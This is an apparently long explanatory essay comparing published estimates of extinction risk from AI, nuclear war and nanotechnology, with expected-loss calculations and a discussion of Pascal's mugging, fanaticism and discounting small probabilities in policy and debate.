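Premise 4 is that the probability of AGI or replicators killing everyone is high enough to matter. Nobody can measure that probability, because neither technology yet exists in the form people fear. The published figures are therefore all judgements, and for the same danger they can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Even so, most people who give figures for both AI and nuclear war think AI is more likely to end humanity, and none of the main sources ranks accidental grey goo above nuclear war.

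### Two early rankings from Oxford

The 2002 article in which Bostrom defined existential risk also lists eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out. He tried to put the most probable first:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
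6. accidental grey goo
7. something unforeseen
8. a physics experiment that goes wrong
9. a natural disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

He offered this order as a basis for discussion and gave no probability for any item. The list covers only sudden extinction. He puts a superintelligence that took over and pursued faulty goals without ending intelligent life in a different category, so fourth place may understate how much he worried about AI. His only overall estimate is that the chance of an existential disaster is at least 25 per cent. He set no date for it, and the same figure would be far more alarming if it applied to the period up to 2100 than if it applied to the period up to the year 10,000.

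Six years later, for *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guess at the chance of each of several kinds of disaster before 2100. These are the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
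| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Accidental grey goo ranks below nuclear war in both sources. It is sixth and nuclear war second in the 2002 source, and the 2008 estimates are 0.5 per cent for grey goo and 1 per cent for nuclear war. Nanotechnology weapons rank above nuclear war in both, so these sources support the claim that "nanotechnology" is a bigger threat than nuclear war only if the term refers to weapons.

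The respondents seem to have accepted the argument about survivors. They thought a nuclear war that killed a billion people was ten times as likely as one that killed everyone, but gave the same figure for both outcomes from AI. The survey included no question about climate change, though several participants wrote in climate disasters as a risk they wanted to add.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, although some people may have skipped a question, such as one about nanotechnology, because they thought the risk was zero. Leaving those people out would make the median too high. The categories also overlap. The figure for all wars is four times the figure for nuclear wars, so people must have had other weapons in mind, perhaps including the nanotechnology weapons in the first row. Everyone who answered had also chosen to attend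 a conference about global catastrophes, where some speakers advocated nanotechnology.

### Where nanotechnology drops out

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), written for the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden, is the last of the main sources to give nanotechnology its own figure. It gives most risks two probabilities. The first is for an "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses and never recovers. The second is for reaching a threshold from which events could lead to such an outcome.

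Their ranking of nuclear war and nanotechnology depends on the severity of the impact. They give nuclear war a five per cent chance of reaching the threshold in the next hundred years, and nanotechnology 0.8 per cent. For an infinite impact, they rate nanotechnology as more likely, at 0.01 per cent compared with 0.005 per cent for nuclear war. Grey goo can't account for most of the nanotechnology figure, because they thought other dangers, such as faster manufacture of weapons, were "orders of magnitude more likely".

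Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers very rough and hoped others would replace them. The evidence behind some of the numbers is thin. For AI, they cite two sources, the 2008 survey and a blog post about people's opinions. They also cite the survey for nanotechnology, but they show no calculation linking its five per cent for nanotechnology weapons to their own figure, which is 500 times lower.

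In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology, which falls under "other anthropogenic risks", a category he put at one in 50 altogether. Aird (2020) included these figures in a public database of existential-risk estimates, along with Ord's warning that he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

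Newer exercises leave out nanotechnology completely. The largest comparison of risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2023. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on the risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and her colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

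| Source | Who gave the figures | Outcome and period | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One philosopher | Sudden extinction, no period | 2nd | 11th (runaway warming) | 4th | Weapons 1st, accident 6th |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | Not asked | 5% | Weapons 5%, accident 0.5% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Two authors, from earlier estimates | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years (200 for climate) | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0–10% | 0.01% |
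| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | Part of "other", 2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.07% | Not asked | 0.4% | Not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists in each risk | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.55% | Not asked | 3% | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | Not asked |

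The figures for the tournament and the AI researchers are medians. The tournament's questions on climate change were about temperatures and technology rather than extinction.

Since 2008, everyone in the table who gives a single figure for both risks has put the risk from AI at least five times as high as the risk from nuclear war, and Ord put it a hundred times as high. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's numbers. His four entries for nanotechnology are closer to one group's opinion at different dates than to four separate findings. They all come from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or people who worked there: two from its 2008 conference, one from Pamlin and Armstrong (Armstrong was on its staff), and one from Ord.

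The newer surveys have no question about nanotechnology, probably because their organisers no longer thought the subject worth one. This doesn't mean that the risk is zero. A debater who says in 2026 that experts put the risk of extinction from nanotechnology at five per cent is quoting an 18-year-old conference poll about weapons.

Aird's database also contains estimates that break the pattern. Those for AI range from James Fodor's 0.05 per cent, for one route to catastrophe within a century, to Buck Shlegeris's 50 per cent. For nuclear war, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster, multiplied the yearly chance of a full-scale war by the lasting damage it might do. He estimated an expected loss of about 0.29 per cent of humanity's long-term potential each year. At that rate, the loss over a century would be about 25 per cent, well above Ord's figure for AI. Sandberg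 put his own numbers into the same model and got 0.051 per cent a year, or about five per cent a century.

Denkenberger's estimate of the damage came from a questionnaire he sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. Still, his result depends on the same doubt about recovery that makes premise 2 uncertain. People who assign nuclear war a tiny existential risk are mostly assuming that survivors would rebuild.

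### What happened when forecasters argued

The tournament's organisers hoped that argument would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, some of which mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading others. Besides extinction, participants forecast the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

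| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Their ranking of the two risks therefore depended on the size of the disaster, while the specialists ranked AI first at both sizes.

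After months of discussion that ran to millions of words, the groups had hardly converged. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about an eighth of the specialists'. Rational people who share their evidence and respect one another's judgement should move closer to agreement, so either the participants had reasons they couldn't put into words or they had little respect for the other side's judgement.

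There are fair reasons to doubt both groups. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with nine per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were less prone to such groupthink, but they had earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. There is little evidence that their skill carries over to technology or to events decades away.

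Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argues that forecasters had little to gain from careful work on the exact figure. If humanity is still here in 2100, neither 0.4 per cent nor three per cent will look wrong, and someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would be only 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters. But the post doesn't treat this as a full explanation, because both groups gave sensible answers to easier questions about disease, for which there are centuries of data.

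Shorter-term forecasts give some evidence about which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. They had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

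This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI, which also predates the release of ChatGPT. But it doesn't show that the specialists' figure is right, because someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep control of it.

The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. But their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at roughly 40 and 30 per cent. If those answers are sincere, much of the disagreement is about timing, and the sceptics are much more worried about AI than a reader would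 infer from their figures for this century.

### How much weight the figures can bear

Human extinction has no base rate from which to start a forecast, whereas a forecaster estimating whether a government will fall this year can start with how often governments fall. The closest substitute is the record of other species. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century. But those species died out from natural causes, so their record is almost no help in estimating the risk from technologies that people have not yet built.

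Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of a low extinction risk than it seems. Bostrom points out that people could only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors had survived, even if life had been wiped out on most planets where it arose. This applies mainly to disasters that leave no survivors. Most nuclear wars would leave billions of people alive to observe them, so the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence of how likely one is.

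Without data, people judge these risks by which arguments they find convincing and which scenarios come easily to mind. Bostrom worried that films and novels make dramatic dangers feel more probable than dull ones, because they rarely show humanity dying suddenly without a fight. Robot uprisings and swarms of tiny machines both make good stories, which is some reason to lower one's estimates for them, though they could still be real dangers.

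The wording of a question can strongly affect the estimates. AI Impacts asked different groups of researchers slightly different questions. The median probability was five per cent for future AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and ten per cent for this happening because humans were unable to control AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Around 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

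Members of the public are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was five per cent. When it showed them the odds of other rare events and let them answer in the form "one in so many", the median fell to about one in 15 million. The example shows that a percentage may mean little to the person giving it, though the effect is presumably much smaller among experts, who are more used to small probabilities.

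Single figures from well-known people have the same problem. Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent on his own view of the arguments, and at 10 to 20 per cent once he allows for what other people think. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in 2019 that one kind of failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about ten per cent. According to Aird, he said of this estimate, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." In 2023 he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He was answering different questions, so the two figures don't conflict.

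Some figures are also conditional. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence will be built this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it will destroy humanity if it is built, should put the risk for the century at 25 per cent. Newspapers often print conditional and unconditional estimates in the same list.

Very small estimates have a further weakness, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A scientist who says that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of disaster is reporting the result of an argument, and the argument may be wrong. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

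P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

For example, suppose an argument about safe factory design puts the chance of accidental grey goo at one in a billion. If there is a one per cent chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and the risk in that case would be one in a thousand, then the total risk is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

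Good scientists do make such mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not add to the reaction. The earlier scientists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere were right, but they seem to have understood that they could be mistaken. Pamlin and Armstrong report that the scientists' document ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

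The same formula lowers very high estimates. Someone may have an argument that implies a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI, but think there is a one in five chance that the argument is unsound, and put the risk at 5 per cent if it is. Their overall estimate should then be 77 per cent. Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95 per cent and LeCun puts it below 0.01 per cent. Either estimate requires being almost certain about how a technology that does not exist yet will behave.

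So a figure such as 0.005 per cent for nuclear war is too precise to mean much. The estimates are better evidence for broad claims. Many informed people, including some who are not easily alarmed, think AI has roughly a one in 200 to one in ten chance of ending humanity this century. That is enough to make premise 4 plausible for AI. The evidence for premise 4 is much older and narrower for weaponised replicators, and there is even less of it for accidental grey goo.

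### A yearly risk and a century's risk

If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Pamlin and Armstrong give the example of a one per cent yearly risk, which becomes 63.4 per cent over a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 9.5 per cent.

Participants in the 2008 survey gave a ten per cent chance to nuclear wars killing at least a billion people in the 92 years to 2100, which is about 0.11 per cent a year. A politician who expects to be in office for five years might reasonably ignore a danger that small, but over a lifetime it is comparable to many risks that people insure against.

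Pamlin and Armstrong point out that insurers often have to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. The specialists' estimate of a three per cent chance of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, is about one in 2,600 a year. That is too unlikely in any single year for the insurers' standard to cover it.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can at least start from some history. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. A crude rule for events that have not yet happened, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, adds two imaginary years to that record, one with a nuclear war and one without. That gives 1/82, or 1.2 per cent, as next year's risk of a nuclear war of any size. Adding only half an imaginary year of each would roughly halve the answer, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of rule.

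Even then, compounding 1.2 per cent for a century gives a 71 per cent chance, which is too high because every peaceful year would be evidence that the true risk was lower. If the rule takes account of this, the chance is 55 per cent. Neither figure allows for changes in politics or weapons, and most of the wars they cover would be much smaller than those in the famine study.

### When AGI and nanotechnology might arrive

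The risk from AGI, unlike the risk from nuclear war, depends on when the technology arrives. The risk is very low until someone builds a sufficiently powerful system and might then be high for a few years, so converting Ord's one in ten per century into 0.1 per cent a year would be misleading.

Forecasts of that date run from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, is at the early end in its August 2026 timelines update. The Forecasting Research Institute is at the late end in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert in that study gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

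The condition makes those dates sound earlier than they are. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. The definition also requires a system to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could be dangerous long before it met that standard, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, so people who use the later dates to judge the danger may expect it too late.

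Definitions and wording affect the estimated dates as much as the estimated probabilities. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, they gave 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

A debater who puts timeframe first would draw opposite conclusions from the two ends of this range. If AGI is likely by 2030, it is about as immediate a danger as nuclear war, and governments have very little time to prepare. If it is more likely around 2050, nuclear war is the greater danger for much of the next two decades, and some of the work on controlling AGI can wait until researchers know more about what it will be like. Forecasters have often underestimated AI since 2022, so it would be unwise to rely on the later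 date.

Molecular nanotechnology has no agreed date. Pamlin and Armstrong thought it very unlikely that every route to it would fail, but they didn't say when one would succeed, and there has been no survey on the question comparable to those on AGI. Individual guesses have ranged from Drexler's ten years for a well-organised programme to titotal's minimum of 60 years at the present rate of research. AI systems that could do the research might shorten any of these timelines.

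This uncertainty makes the old estimate of five per cent for nanotechnology weapons look high. For these weapons to cause extinction by 2100, someone has to build them, someone has to release them, and the defences have to fail. If the chance of anyone building them by then is one in four, the five per cent estimate requires a one in five chance that, once built, they would kill everyone before the century ends.

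## Multiplying probability by magnitude

Premise 5 is that decision-makers should rank risks by expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the magnitude of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a one per cent chance of eight billion deaths and a nine per cent chance of one billion deaths give an expected loss of 0.01 × 8 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.17 billion deaths. This figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and not a forecast that 170 million people will die. It allows decision-makers to compare a rare, total disaster with a likelier, smaller one on the same scale.

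### A worked comparison

The 2008 Oxford conference survey suits this calculation because Sandberg and Bostrom asked about disasters of several sizes. The median estimates were a ten per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a one per cent chance that they would kill everyone. That leaves nine per cent for nuclear wars that kill at least a billion people but leave survivors.

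The table does the same for three other dangers. In the first results column, the world population is eight billion and every disaster short of extinction kills one billion people. In the second, a nuclear war short of extinction kills five billion instead. The third keeps that higher toll and counts extinction as the loss of 100 times the present population, to allow for future generations.

| Danger | Extinction | At least 1 billion dead, with survivors | Expected loss (billions) | Nuclear toll of 5 billion | Extinction counts 100 times |
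|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 40 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 9% | 0.17 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 4 |

If a nuclear war kills a billion people, the expected loss from AI is more than twice that from nuclear war. But a billion deaths is the minimum for a war in this category, and the largest war in the famine study left more than five billion people without food. With a toll of five billion, nuclear war ranks first. Its expected loss equals AI's at a toll of about 3.6 billion, so for someone who counts only people alive now, the order of the two depends largely on how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The comparison in the second column is also a little unfair to nanotechnology weapons. If they too killed five billion people whenever they left survivors,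 their expected loss would be 0.65 billion and they would rank first again.

AI moves back above nuclear war in the last column, but a multiple far smaller than 100 would be enough to put it there. The two are equal when extinction counts as 1.4 times the present population, so anyone who gives all future generations together half the weight of the people now alive would put AI first.

As the multiple grows, deaths short of extinction affect the ranking less, until it depends only on which danger is more likely to kill everyone. No multiple would rank a nanotechnology accident above nuclear war, because the respondents thought the accident was half as likely to cause extinction.

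Subtracting one median from another is only illustrative. Suppose three people give AI these chances of killing a billion people and of killing everyone: 5 and 1 per cent, 5 and 5 per cent, and 20 and 10 per cent. Both medians are 5 per cent, so the subtraction gives a zero chance of an AI disaster with survivors, although two of the three people think one is possible. The table also leaves out disasters that kill between a million and a billion people. The survey implies a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war in that range, and if such a war killed 100 million people on average, it would add 0.02 billion to the expected loss.

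Newer estimates produce the same reversals. With the specialists' medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, the first set of assumptions gives 0.33 billion expected deaths from AI and 0.12 billion from nuclear war. Under the second set, the figure for AI is still 0.33 billion, but nuclear war rises to 0.42 billion. With the superforecasters' medians, the two risks are almost equal under the first set, at just under 0.05 billion each, and nuclear war is four times as bad under the second. In that last case, extinction would have to count as the loss of nearly seven times the present population for AI to match nuclear war.

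### When a tiny chance decides everything

Probabilities still matter if extinction counts 100 times as much as a catastrophe followed by recovery, but they matter much less if there is no limit to how bad extinction can be. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, Bostrom's figure for a long future on Earth, a one in two million chance of extinction would be as bad as the certain death of five billion people followed by full recovery. With the 10³⁶ lives of a settled galaxy, the same would be true of a chance of one in 200 million billion billion, which nobody can tell from zero.

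*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave this problem its name. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky wrote the number as 3^^^^3, in a notation for repeated powers where each added arrow (^) makes the number vastly larger. With two arrows, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

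The threat is hard to dismiss under some formal theories of reasoning, which make a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. A very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so naming a bigger number makes the threat only slightly less probable but the stakes vastly larger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system applying such a theory literally would not dismiss the stranger as a person would. He admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

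*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue in which a mugger who forgot his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

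Pascal's mistake may be to fix the probability before he hears how much the mugger is promising. Earlier in the dialogue he is more careful and says that the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If his confidence fell tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But such a general rule would make people too sceptical. An astronomer who saw an asteroid heading for Earth would have to distrust her telescope just because so many future lives depended on what she saw.

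Another reply is that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky objects that they would have to cancel exactly, because with stakes this large, even the smallest difference between them would determine whether to pay.

The example seems less silly in a version without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. The stranger bases his argument on existential-risk research, a plausible account of humanity's long future, and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect that future.

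### The case for accepting the result

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is always better than a certain, modest one. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second studies whether, in the very distant future, an exotic form of matter could run computers that support endless happy lives. Even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, multiplying probability by magnitude gives the research the higher value.

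Wilkinson says this goes against his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. Many people considered an operation with a one per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to doubt people's sense of how small a probability is, but weaker reasons to doubt the judgement that nobody should let a person die for odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

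His better argument is that every alternative has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, with a story about a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at 99.9 per cent of that chance, then a thousand, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps the chance is less than one in 10²¹, and the man dies that night.

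There are three possible responses, all uncomfortable. The first is to take every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. The second is to refuse one of the swaps, which they call timid because it means no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for that tiny extra risk. The third is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

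The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. The value of a good deed then depends on how close the world already is to the limit. To know how much a new life would add, someone might have to find out how many people lived well in ancient Egypt or in a distant galaxy. A limit can also make small harms matter too much. Suppose a coin toss gives ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. If ten billion years is close to the limit, it would be wrong to accept one more second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads.

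Recklessness has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a half chance of winning two units of value, a quarter chance of four, an eighth chance of eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless player should therefore prefer the gamble to any prize she could actually win from it, so she would always be disappointed with the result. She should also give up any finite good for any chance, however small, of an infinite one.

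Philosophers are still arguing about this. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined the arguments from Egypt and distant galaxies, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument from Egypt against Russell's objections. Beckstead and Thomas are right that every option has problems, but a limit on value seems the least harmful in practice. A government with a limit might go wrong in choices about 10⁸⁰ years of happiness, which it will never face, while one without a limit could go wrong whenever somebody described a large enough disaster.

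### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to stop the mugger is to ignore small probabilities. Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had suggested it in 1714. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes this definition: "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility".

Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the choice affects which of these dangers count. At one in 10,000, a government would ignore Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005 per cent chance that nuclear war ends civilisation for good, while their 0.01 per cent for nanotechnology would exactly equal the threshold. At one in a million, both would count.

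Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A risk of one in 50,000 a year is below one in 10,000, but over a century it comes to about one in 500. Any outcome also falls below the threshold if it is described in enough detail.

Beckstead and Thomas fix the second problem with tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end. They think it still gives absurd results near the threshold. The smallest benefit would beat the largest imaginable one if its probability were just above the threshold and the other's just below. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore a possibility have no reason to make it less likely or less bad. For example, a laboratory that judged the escape of a replicator to be less likely than its threshold would have no reason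 to add safeguards against it.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no precise version of the idea can work, because each one either brings fanaticism back or leads to circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Ignoring small probabilities might not remove extinction from the calculation. The 2008 respondents put the chance of extinction from all causes at 19 per cent, far above any sensible threshold for ignoring a risk. If a government applies the threshold to that total, a small reduction in the risk from one cause still counts because it lowers the total. A government that applies the threshold to each cause separately could ignore a thousand small dangers that together are likely to kill everyone. Petra Kosonen also argues that discounting small probabilities need not defeat concern for the far future, according to a summary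 of her *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

### Whether AGI and grey goo are muggings

The argument about AGI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Most of the estimates in the recent surveys are between 0.4 and ten per cent, and Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, puts the risk above 95 per cent. Those estimates may be wrong, but that is a question about the evidence on AI, since the mathematics would be the same for any danger with a three per cent chance of killing everyone.

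The argument also doesn't depend on an unlimited future. Counting extinction as 100 times the present population limits the possible loss to 800 billion lives, and AI still ranks well ahead of nuclear war. With the same limit, the mugger's threat carries almost no weight. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, a threat to all 800 billion lives is an expected loss of less than a ten-thousandth of one life.

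Accidental grey goo is much closer to a Pascal's mugging. The 0.5 per cent estimate from the 2008 survey is not tiny, but the true probability may be far lower. If it were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives counting only people alive now, or eight million if the count were limited to 800 billion lives. Only someone who valued the future far more highly would give the risk more weight than that.

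Even then, a fanatic who multiplied both probabilities by 10³⁶ lives would rank nuclear war above grey goo, unless he thought nuclear war less likely to cause extinction. Multiplying by so many lives favors an unlikely danger only over harms that could not cause extinction. In the debaters' stock example, grey goo could outweigh an economic collapse this way, though the collapse might lead to nuclear war.

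Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes small probabilities that are well-established chances, like those in a lottery, from those that only express someone's uncertainty about how the world works. It may be reasonable to round the second kind down to zero, even if one would never do so with the first. A figure of one in 100,000 for grey goo is of the second kind, because it isn't based on a count of actual escapes.

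Poorly grounded figures can also be too low, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned. Rounding down is safest when nobody can explain how the disaster would happen. Nobody can explain the mugger's magic, but Freitas could describe a replicator's copying time, waste heat and rate of spread. Accidental grey goo should therefore rank low, but not be given a probability of zero.

Weaponised replicators are harder to rank because there is no good way to choose between estimates of their probability. They would rank alongside AI at the survey's five per cent, but below nuclear war in every column of the table if the figure were a hundred times lower.

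### Weak chains in debate

Debaters independently discovered something like Pascal's mugging. In an article for Ethos Debate, Harrison Durland describes the first round he judged. The affirmative team proposed giving China robots to clear an overpopulation of jellyfish. The negative team replied that this would tip a territorial dispute in the South China Sea in China's favour, that China would become more aggressive, and that a miscalculation would then lead to nuclear war.

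The chain is weak even with fairly generous invented numbers. Suppose the robots have a ten per cent chance of deciding the dispute, and deciding it has a 20 per cent chance of making China more aggressive. Suppose also that this aggression leads to a serious miscalculation one time in ten, that one such miscalculation in ten leads to nuclear war, and that one such war in 20 kills everyone. The chance of extinction through this chain is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 100,000.

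The affirmative team called the argument absurd and unlikely, which Durland thought was the wrong answer. A one in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, which is probably a worse outcome than leaving a great many jellyfish in the sea. The better answer is that the plan could also make war less likely. The jellyfish were causing mass starvation, so clearing them might make China less desperate, and cooperation might improve relations. If those effects reduced the chance of extinction by one in 50,000, the plan would make everyone safer on balance.

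Durland uses the film *Batman v Superman* to make the same point. Batman reasons that he must destroy Superman if there is even a one per cent chance of Superman turning against humanity. But Superman is more likely to save humanity from an asteroid than to destroy it, and attacking him might turn him into an enemy. The probability used in the multiplication should be the change in risk that a decision causes, counting both increases and decreases. The same is true of AGI, which might protect people from other dangers.

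Coaches also complain that debaters spend too much time on whether a war would kill everyone and too little on whether the plan would cause the war. The early steps are usually the weakest, and every later harm depends on them. Halving the chance that the robots affect the dispute would halve the 80,000, however many extinction scenarios the other team added at the end.

Treating every long argument this way would be unfair. The argument about AGI has four steps, and the probability of each should be estimated as if the earlier ones had already happened. If the first has a 50 per cent chance and each later one then has an 80 per cent chance, the total is about 26 per cent, compared with about six per cent if every step is given a 50 per cent chance. The steps towards an AI catastrophe are connected, unlike those in the jellyfish argument, which is weak because its steps have little to do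 with one another.

### Other rules for catastrophic risks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to the standard theory of rational choice: unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities may matter most here, since estimates of one danger's probability can differ by a factor of a hundred.

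The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can't rank these dangers because every option has the same worst outcome. Everyone might still die in a nuclear war if a government bans AGI, or be killed by AGI if it abolishes nuclear weapons instead. A government could consider only plausible worst cases, but then it would have to judge probabilities again.

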